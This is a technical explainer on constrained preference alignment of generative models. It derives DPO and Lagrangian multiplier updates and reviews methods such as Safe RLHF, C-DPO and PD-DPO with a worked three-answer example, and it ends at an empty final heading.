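# Constrained and Lagrangian methods for aligning generative models with preferences

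## What is constrained preference alignment, and what does a multiplier do?

Constrained preference alignment trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to produce outputs that people prefer while keeping some measured quantity, usually harm, within a stated limit on average. It combines preference learning with constrained optimisation. In preference learning, people (or a second model that stands in for them) compare two outputs and mark the better one, and training shifts the model towards outputs like the marked ones. Constrained optimisation maximises one quantity subject to a limit on another, usually with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number that sets how much each unit of violation counts against the objective. The engineer does not have to guess this number because an algorithm learns it, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it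 while the model is under the limit.

One reason to set a separate limit on harm is that a single preference label can hide a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. An annotator who may give only one verdict has to weigh the two qualities without recording how. Annotators in the study agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single verdict, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Constrained alignment keeps these judgements separate throughout training, treating helpfulness as a reward to raise and harm as a cost to limit.

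### Preference pairs and the regularised objective

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, a winner that the annotator preferred and a loser that the annotator rejected. Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how the labels arise. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the probability of preferring one output is a logistic function of the difference between two rewards:

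$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, point out that complex and diverse human preferences can violate the assumption behind these figures, and they develop one method that doesn't need it.

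The formula uses only differences in reward. If every answer to a prompt gained 10 points, no preference probability would change, so pairs alone cannot determine the absolute level of a score. This is harmless for a reward, but it matters a good deal for a cost, because a limit such as "at most 0" applies to the absolute level.

As a running example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference model (the model before alignment) gives each answer with probability 1/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time.

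A model that simply maximised reward would always answer A. In practice the reward is an estimate, and it is reliable only for outputs similar to the ones that annotators compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason to keep the trained model close to the reference, along with the need to preserve variety in its outputs. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away:

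$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here π is the trained model, and both averages are taken over prompts and the outputs π produces. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

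### From the tilted distribution to the DPO loss

The regularised objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra suffice to find it. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of the reward minus β times the log ratio of the two models. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference with the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

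The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this definition for r and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π\* and the best value is β log Z(x). This optimum is called the tilted distribution, which is the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward.

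In the example, with β = 1, the three answers have weights proportional to e², e and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the best value is log Z = 1.309. A smaller β shifts more probability to answer A, which gets 0.867 at β = 0.5.

Knowing the formula does not yet give a usable model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, and for a language model that means every possible text. The older route, RLHF, avoids the sum in two stages. Engineers fit a reward model to the pairs, then run reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights towards higher scores. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

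$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of the winner and the loser. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the log ratios of the tilted distribution to the reference are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309 for A, B and C. Each is 1.309, or log Z, below the true reward, but the gaps between successive values are exactly 1, the same as for the true rewards.

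What remains is a probability of the observed label that involves only the optimal model and the reference. DPO replaces the unknown optimum with the trainable model and maximises the likelihood of the labels. Write y_w for the winner, y_l for the loser and ρ(y) for the log ratio of the trainable model to the reference. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

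Training starts from the reference model, where both log ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2. Each gradient step then raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF and much simpler to run.

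The derivation requires the labels to come from the same score that the model is supposed to optimise, which is no longer the case once a cost is added to that score. It also requires the log-probability of a given output to be computable, which it isn't for a diffusion model.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Now give every output a second score, the cost c(x, y), and set a threshold b. The constrained problem is

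$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le b.$$

In the example, the costs of A, B and C are 1, −1 and −1, and the threshold is 0. Answer A has the highest reward and is the only harmful answer. The reference model has an average cost of −1/3, so it is feasible, meaning it satisfies the constraint. The tilted distribution found above has an average cost of 0.665 − 0.335 = 0.33, which is above the threshold, so training on reward alone has made a feasible model infeasible.

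This constraint limits the average cost over prompts and outputs, so it does not forbid any particular answer, and very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most 0, then relaxed this to a limit on the average because guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is hard with reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues describe the relaxation as the step that makes training tractable, and much of the later work adopts it. In the small example, banning every costly answer would remove A and leave an objective value of about 0.215, whereas the average limit still allows A half the time and reaches 1.251.

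To handle the constraint, move it into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - b\big).$$

For a fixed λ this is the ordinary alignment problem again, with the combined score r − λc in the place of the reward. Its solution is therefore another tilted distribution, as Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

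$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The dual function D(λ) is the best value of the Lagrangian for a given λ. It too has a closed form, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, put to use. In the present notation it reads

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y)-b)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

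For any λ ≥ 0, the dual function D(λ) is an upper bound on the objective a feasible model can achieve. A feasible model has an average cost of at most b, so the multiplier term in its Lagrangian is never negative. The model's objective is therefore no larger than its Lagrangian, which is no larger than D(λ). Minimising D over λ ≥ 0 gives the tightest of these bounds. Strong duality holds when the tightest bound equals the best objective value among feasible models.

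Strong duality holds here because the objective is concave in the probabilities, the average cost is linear in them, and Slater's condition is met. The objective is concave because the average reward is linear and subtracting the KL penalty adds a concave term. Liu and colleagues prove this by computing the second derivative for each output, −β/π(y|x), which is negative. Slater's condition requires that some model have an average cost strictly below b. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, argue that such a model is easy to obtain in practice if one can ignore usefulness, because a model that refuses anything potentially unsafe will do.

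The example also shows why strict feasibility matters. If the threshold were −1, the only feasible models would be those that never answer A, and they would have no slack. The tilted distribution always gives A some probability, however large λ becomes, so the multiplier would have to grow without limit. Strict feasibility rules this out. Wachi and colleagues show that the optimal λ is at most the gap between the optimal objective and a strictly safe model's objective, divided by that model's slack. With the threshold at 0, the reference model is strictly safe, with an objective of 1 and slack of 1/3, so the bound is (1.251 − 1) ÷ (1/3), or about 0.75.

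All of this concerns the set of all probability distributions, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights can reach only some of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that the problem is not convex in those weights, so a gap can reappear when optimizing over them.

Finding the multiplier is a matter of following a slope. The derivative of the dual function is b minus the average cost of the model π_λ, so gradient descent with step size η gives the rule

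$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c(x,y)] - b)\big).$$

A violation raises λ, slack lowers it, and the maximum keeps it from going negative. Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 1, the example has a violation of 0.330, so λ becomes 0.330. The new tilted distribution has an average cost of 0.013, so λ becomes 0.343. At that point the average cost is zero to six decimal places. The table lists these steps and includes λ = 1 for comparison.

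| λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average cost | Reward minus KL penalty | Dual value D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 1.309 | 1.309 |
| 0.330 | 0.506 | 0.361 | 0.133 | 0.013 | 1.256 | 1.251 |
| 0.343 | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.000 | 1.251 | 1.251 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | −0.576 | 0.877 | 1.453 |

At the optimum, the constrained problem and the dual function have the same value, about 1.251, so strong duality holds. The models in the first two rows have a higher objective only because they break the limit. Respecting the limit lowers the objective by 1.309 − 1.251 = 0.058. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective rises as the threshold is loosened, so moving the threshold from 0 to 0.01 would add about 0.343 × 0.01, or 0.0034. If the threshold were 0.5, the unconstrained model would already comply and λ would stay at zero.

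Two steps are unusually few, and the curvature of the dual function explains why. Huang and colleagues show that this curvature equals the variance of the cost under the current model, averaged over prompts and divided by β. In the example, the cost at the optimum is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the variance is 1 and a step of size 1 is almost exactly right. This is not guaranteed in general. If the costs are ten times larger, the same step size never converges. Instead, λ jumps to 3.3 when the right value is 0.034, the average cost drops to nearly −10, λ falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats.

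### How a constraint differs from a hand-picked weight

Once λ is fixed, the Lagrangian is mathematically the same expression as in the older practice of subtracting a weighted penalty from the reward. But a constraint lets a person set the acceptable average cost directly, while picking the weight by hand means setting an exchange rate between reward and cost and finding out afterwards what average cost it produces.

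The right weight is hard to guess. In the example, a seemingly neutral weight of 1 gives an average cost of −0.576, far below the limit, and lowers the objective from 1.251 to 0.877. A weight of 0.1 leaves the average cost at 0.24, which breaches the limit. A good weight also doesn't carry over to another reward model. If a retrained model doubles the rewards to 4, 2 and 0, the weight of 0.343 that was exactly right before gives an average cost of 0.53, and the correct multiplier becomes 0.937. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that, in practice, choosing weights by hand is slow, depends on the dataset, and doesn't guarantee that the result will meet a stated requirement.

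In the regularised problem, one can find the optimal multiplier λ first and then train with it as a fixed weight, because each λ has exactly one tilted distribution and the one at the optimal λ solves the constrained problem. This depends on the KL penalty. With β = 0 in the example, the best feasible model answers A half the time and B half the time, for an average reward of 1.5, but no fixed λ makes that mixture the only optimum. The combined score is highest for A when λ is below 0.5 and highest for B when λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two tie, so every mixture of them scores the same, including the one that always answers A and has an average cost of 1.

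*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this failure in a simple reinforcement learning problem in which no linear combination of rewards can induce the best policy. Wachi and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing λ and solving the unconstrained problem is always safe. The warning is narrower for models with a KL penalty, because a fixed weight works if it is the right one, though finding it is difficult.

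### Where the method came from

The constrained formulation entered language-model training in 2023 through reinforcement learning. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on harmlessness comparisons, then alternated between updating the language model with PPO and updating the multiplier. Comparisons show which response is more harmful but not whether either is acceptable, so annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. The training loss pushed the cost of unsafe responses above 0 and that of safe ones below it, which amounts to comparing every response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly 0. Huang and colleagues later avoided the need for a fixed zero point by requiring the trained model to score better than the reference model by a set margin,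 so that any unknown shift in the score cancels.

Annotators judged 53.08% of responses to the evaluation prompts from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, to be harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, that share fell to 2.45%. Between rounds, the team also attacked the model by hand to find weak spots and collected new labels, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

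A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and the three highest improved one quality but worsened the other. The weights 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the learned multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison shows that learning the multiplier avoids a search for a good fixed weight. It is weaker evidence that no fixed weight can match the learned multiplier, because the tested weights are widely spaced and the best one may lie between two of them.

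In the same year, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used constraints for a different purpose, to prevent overoptimization. A reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and past a certain point a higher reward goes with worse text. Moskovitz and colleagues located these points for two automatic rewards in a dialogue task, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. They then used the points as thresholds and multipliers to hold each reward there. Two of their constrained variants beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the fixed weights had been tuned with a search of equal size. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The base model was GPT-2, already old at the time, and the evaluation used an average of other automatic metrics with no human ratings, so the experiment is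 better evidence for the mechanism than for how well it would work in a modern system.

Both methods are now outdated as practical recipes. Liu and colleagues describe the PPO-based approach as resource-intensive and unstable, and much of the later work keeps the constrained problem but replaces reinforcement learning with DPO-style losses. Theoretical work on the reinforcement-learning approach has continued. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as an open-ended sequence of interactions and proves convergence for two algorithms that need no fitted reward model.

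### Two kinds of generator

Everything so far applies to any model that assigns probabilities to its outputs, but some models generate outputs in ways that make those probabilities harder to compute.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

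$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{i}\log\pi\big(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big).$$

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09 and its log-likelihood is −0.693 − 1.609 − 0.105 ≈ −2.408. The network can compute this log-likelihood exactly in one pass over the text. DPO needs four such log-likelihoods for each preference pair, for the winner and the loser under both the trained model and the reference model.

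Diffusion models, which generate images and video among other things, work by removing noise. Their training begins with the reverse operation, noising. Take a clean output y₀, draw random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

$$y_t = \alpha_t\,y_0 + s_t\,\varepsilon.$$

The index t is the noise level. As t rises, the signal share αₜ shrinks and the noise share sₜ grows, until almost nothing of the original remains. The network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the prompt, and it has to predict the noise that went in. Its squared mistake is the denoising error:

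$$\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x)\big\|^2.$$

Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 2, the signal share is 0.8, the noise share is 0.6 and the noise draw is −0.5. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.3. If the network guesses that the noise is −0.2, the denoising error is 0.3² = 0.09. Training repeats this over many images, noise levels and draws, and lowers the average error.

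Predicting noise turns out to be a way of learning the shape of the data distribution. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image, and the guess with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the noise over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. That mean is directly related to the score function, the gradient of the log-density of noisy data:

$$\nabla_{y_t}\log p_t(y_t\mid x) = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid y_t, x]}{s_t}.$$

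The score function gives the direction in which each noisy image becomes more probable. It is unrelated to the reward and cost scores above. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes small steps in these directions while lowering the noise level. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. A single image can take from a few steps to a thousand, and the sequence of intermediate images is its denoising trajectory.

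Flow models also connect data and noise by a path, often a straight line, and the network learns the velocity at each point along it. On a straight path from data to noise, the target velocity is the noise minus the clean output, and the training loss is again a squared error. The sampler follows the velocity backwards from noise to data, usually without adding randomness. With Gaussian noise, a simple formula converts the velocity into the score function and back.

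Neither kind of model provides the log-likelihood of a finished image the way a language model does for a finished text. In a diffusion sampler that adds noise, many trajectories can end in the same image, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them. The log-ratios in the DPO loss therefore need a computable substitute, usually one built from denoising errors.

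## Why can a cost constraint not simply be added to the DPO loss?

Adding a cost constraint to the DPO loss would bring back most of the work that DPO avoids. The constraint could be written as a penalty of λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. The DPO loss measures how well a model fits the labels on a fixed set of pairs, but the average cost depends on the outputs that the model itself would produce. Computing the penalty therefore requires sampling new outputs and scoring them throughout training.

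The sum also has the wrong optimum. The DPO loss has the same best model as the regularised objective, but it penalises departures from that model differently. When a cost term moves the model away from the DPO optimum, the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains, so the same λ could give different models on different datasets even with identical rewards and costs.

A better starting point is the Lagrangian, which for a fixed λ is an ordinary alignment problem with the score r − λc. Running DPO on that score should give the right model, but annotators do not label pairs by r − λc, and comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the cost scale.

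### Labels for the wrong score

Datasets for constrained alignment, such as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, have two preference labels for each pair of responses. The helpfulness label reflects the reward r, and the harmlessness label reflects the cost c. But DPO needs labels that reflect r − λc, the score the model is meant to optimise.

In the running example, the answers A, B and C have combined scores of 2 − λ, 1 + λ and λ. A leads B by 1 − 2λ, so the correct labels for this pair depend on the multiplier:

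| λ | Lead of A over B in r − λc | Share of labels that should favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.343 (the optimum) | 0.314 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |

The order of A and B reverses at λ = 0.5, but the annotators' verdicts do not depend on λ. They call A more helpful than B 73% of the time and more harmful 88% of the time. DPO on the helpfulness verdicts gives the unconstrained model, whose average cost of 0.33 exceeds the limit. DPO on the harmlessness verdicts gives a very safe model, with a probability of 0.06 for A and 0.47 each for B and C, but this model no longer favors B over C.

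Pooling the two sets of verdicts does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of each, A wins 43% of its comparisons with B and 50% of those with C, and B wins 62% of its comparisons with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score should be 0.30 below B's and B's should be 0.47 above C's, which would put A 0.17 above C. But A's 50% win rate against C implies that their scores are equal. No set of scores fits all three win rates, because averaging the outputs of two logistic functions is not the same as applying the logistic function to the average score. Changing the proportions of the two sets changes the fitted scores, but they still do not match r − λc.

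### Comparisons leave the zero of cost open

Like rewards, costs affect comparisons only through their differences. In the example, the costs (1, −1, −1), (3, 1, 1) and (0, −2, −2) therefore predict the same verdicts, but they lead to different results when the threshold is 0. The first set gives the multiplier of 0.343. Under the second, no model can satisfy the constraint, and λ grows without bound. Under the third, every model satisfies it, so λ stays at zero and the trained model gives the harmful answer A two times in three.

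This ambiguity affects only the search for λ. For a given λ, adding a constant to the costs leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the normalising constant absorbs it. Comparisons are therefore enough to train the model, but not to check whether it meets the limit.

As in Safe RLHF, safe/unsafe labels on single responses can supply the missing zero. Write y_h for the more harmful response in a pair and y_s for the safer one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. For each pair, the cost model of Dai and colleagues minimises

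$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_s)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(y_h)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_s\,c(y_s)\big).$$

The first term orders the two responses, and the other two fix the zero.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the ranking of responses can outweigh their safety labels. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the loss still raises the cost of the slightly worse one. A prompt with k responses also yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. In the paper's toy example with five responses, one labelled safe ends up with a positive cost.

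The gradients show how this can happen. Suppose all five responses are safe and start at a cost of 0. The most harmful one appears in four comparisons, each of which pushes its cost up with a force of 0.5. Its one label pushes down with a force of 0.5, so the cost rises above zero. However, the loss above includes both labels every time a pair appears, so each label also counts four times and the forces cancel at the start. The conflict also need not last, since costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 satisfy all ten comparisons and all five labels. Pandit and colleagues call the problem structural and say that it worsens as the dataset grows, but it is better described as a risk that depends on how often each label counts, how noisy the verdicts are and how freely the model can set its scores.

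Pandit and colleagues find misplaced zeros in practice. In one example, a user asks how a character in a book could realistically pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model from Safe RLHF scores this response at 0.80, and any score above zero counts as unsafe. They attribute such errors to sensitivity to keywords, a separate fault from the one they find in the comparisons.

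Their alternative is to train a classifier on safe/unsafe labels instead of comparisons and use its output, a number between 0 and 1, as the cost. The classifier agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. A threshold on this cost is easy to interpret because it limits the average predicted probability of harm. However, the labels no longer separate mild harm from severe harm. The labelling rule is also strict, counting any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

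### C-DPO relabels the pairs

Liu and colleagues deal with the wrong labels by making new ones. Their method, constrained DPO (C-DPO), needs a trained reward model and a trained cost model, which score every response in the dataset once. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. For each pair, compute r − λc for both responses and mark the one with the higher value as the winner.
2. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs.
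3. Sample answers from the resulting model and estimate their average cost with the cost model.
4. Use that estimate in the usual dual update of λ.

The winner of a pair changes when λ passes the difference in reward divided by the difference in cost, which for A and B is 1/2 = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that this gives the correct model for each λ under two conditions. The new labels must be random draws from the Bradley–Terry model with the score r − λc, and there must be enough of them to recover that score. Their implementation does not meet the first condition because, to save computation, it always picks the response with the higher score, however small the difference.

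In the three-answer example, A should beat B in 58% of the labels at λ = 0.343, but the shortcut makes A the winner every time. It produces the same labels at λ = 0 and at λ = 0.49, so the multiplier has no effect on training anywhere in that range. Unanimous labels also have no finite best fit, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens. The KL penalty therefore no longer limits how far the model moves, and only stopping training does. With long training, the model would always answer A for λ below 0.5 and always answer B above it, and the multiplier would hover around 0.5 instead of settling at 0.343. The effect is milder in a large dataset, because the labels of different pairs flip at different values of λ, so the overall mix changes gradually.

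Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on BeaverTails. They then ran C-DPO on 15,000 pairs with a threshold of 0 and a starting multiplier of λ = 0.5. In each round, they sampled four answers to each of 1,000 prompts to estimate the violation. The multiplier settled near 0.4 after several rounds. The algorithm records every round and returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit, which may not be the last one.

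The evaluation used 2,000 test prompts with five answers each, and the figures after the ± signs are the spread across answers. Beaver-v1 is a published model from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
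| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

DPO without a constraint has the highest reward and the highest cost. With λ = 0.4, C-DPO retains about two-thirds of that reward and brings the average cost just under the limit, to −0.58. If the spreads are standard deviations, the sampling error of the mean cost is between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on how similar the five answers to a prompt are. The true average is therefore probably below zero, though not by a wide margin. The limit applies only to the average, and with a spread of 16.70, many individual answers still have positive costs.

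The table reports results for chosen values of λ. It shows that relabelling moves a model along the trade-off between reward and cost, while the separate training curve is the evidence that the updates find a suitable point on it. Beaver-v1 is an imperfect comparison because it started from an older model, Alpaca-7B, and is far more cautious than C-DPO at λ = 0.4. C-DPO at λ = 1 is a closer match, with 2.5 more reward and 2.2 more cost than Beaver-v1.

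C-DPO does not use reinforcement learning, and it ran on a single 40 GB GPU. But it needs two scoring models and a new round of DPO each time λ changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on scoring models gives up one of the main attractions of DPO, which is not having to train a reward model.

### PD-DPO leaves the labels alone

Primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), introduced by Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) in *Primal-Dual Direct Preference Optimization for Constrained LLM Alignment*, keeps the original preference judgments and changes the loss to fit them. The paper has changed a great deal since it first appeared in October 2025. The current version, by Wei, Guo and colleagues with Du as the last author, adds a second method and new experiments.

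The derivation begins with the tilted distribution for a fixed λ > 0. As before, ρ denotes the log ratio of a model to the reference, and ρ_λ is that log ratio for the optimal model π_λ. Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution gives

$$r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_\lambda(y) + \beta\log Z_\lambda(x).$$

Ordinary DPO would put the left-hand side into the label likelihood, but no labels follow this score. Labels that follow c do exist, so solve for c:

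$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho_\lambda(y) - \beta\log Z_\lambda(x)\Big).$$

The probability that annotators judge y_h more harmful than y_s is σ(c(y_h) − c(y_s)). The normalising constant cancels in the subtraction, as it does in DPO:

$$P(y_h \text{ more harmful}\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s) - \beta\big(\rho_\lambda(y_h) - \rho_\lambda(y_s)\big)\Big]\right).$$

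The reward difference is still unknown. However, ordinary DPO on the helpfulness verdicts gives a reward-aligned model π_r, and the log ratio ρ_r of that model contains the difference:

$$r(x,y_h) - r(x,y_s) = \beta\big(\rho_r(y_h) - \rho_r(y_s)\big).$$

Substituting this and replacing the unknown optimum with the trainable model gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\rho_r(y_h) - \rho_\theta(y_h) - \rho_r(y_s) + \rho_\theta(y_s)\Big]\right)\right].$$

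Training therefore takes two stages, DPO for helpfulness and then this loss on the harmlessness pairs. Neither stage needs a reward or cost model.

One more line of algebra makes the loss easier to interpret. Both ρ_r and ρ_θ subtract the log-probability of the same reference model, so the reference drops out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

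This is ordinary DPO on the harmlessness pairs, with the safer response as the winner, the reward-aligned model as the reference, and β/λ in place of β. SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, uses the same form with a weight fixed in advance. Unlike in C-DPO, changing λ here does not change the labels, only how far the model must move from the reference to fit them.

The running example confirms the result. The reward-aligned model has a log-probability gap of 1 between A and B. The harmlessness verdicts correspond to a cost difference of 2, so at λ = 0.343 and β = 1 the loss is lowest when the gap narrows by 0.343 × 2 = 0.686. The remaining gap is 0.314, which equals A's lead over B in the combined score.

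### Updating the multiplier from safe/unsafe labels

Minimizing the loss gives a model for each λ, but the loss contains only comparisons, so checking whether the model meets the cost constraint requires other data. PD-DPO uses absolute labels for this. Du and colleagues assume that an annotator flags an answer with cost c as high-cost with probability σ(c), so annotators split evenly on an answer with cost 0. In the example, 73% of them would flag A, and 27% would flag each of B and C. When several annotators judge the same answer and a share z flag it, the log-odds log(z/(1 − z)) estimates its cost.

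The labelled answers come from the reference model, while the limit applies to the trained model. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each answer's cost by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. With N labelled answers, the estimate of the average cost is

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\,\log\frac{z_i}{1-z_i}.$$

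In the example, the reference model gives each answer a probability of 1/3. The model at λ = 0 gives them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. The estimate is (2.00 − 0.73 − 0.27)/3, or 0.33, which matches the true average cost. The multiplier then follows the usual dual update. It must stay above a small positive floor, because the loss divides by λ, and below a fixed ceiling.

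This procedure reuses old labels and needs no fresh samples, but the estimate can be unreliable. For text, each answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the trained model's and the reference's token probabilities. If the trained model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability 5% higher than the reference does, that answer has a weight of about 131, and a handful of such answers can dominate the average.

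The algorithm has a second weakness when each answer has only one label, as in the language-model experiments. The share z is then 0 or 1 and its log-odds is infinite, so the algorithm clips the estimated cost to C or −C. On average, an answer with true cost c contributes C·tanh(c/2) to the estimate, so a cost of 10 counts only 1.3 times as much as a cost of 2. The algorithm therefore controls something closer to the balance between unsafe and safe answers than to the average cost in the original problem.

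### What the theorems guarantee

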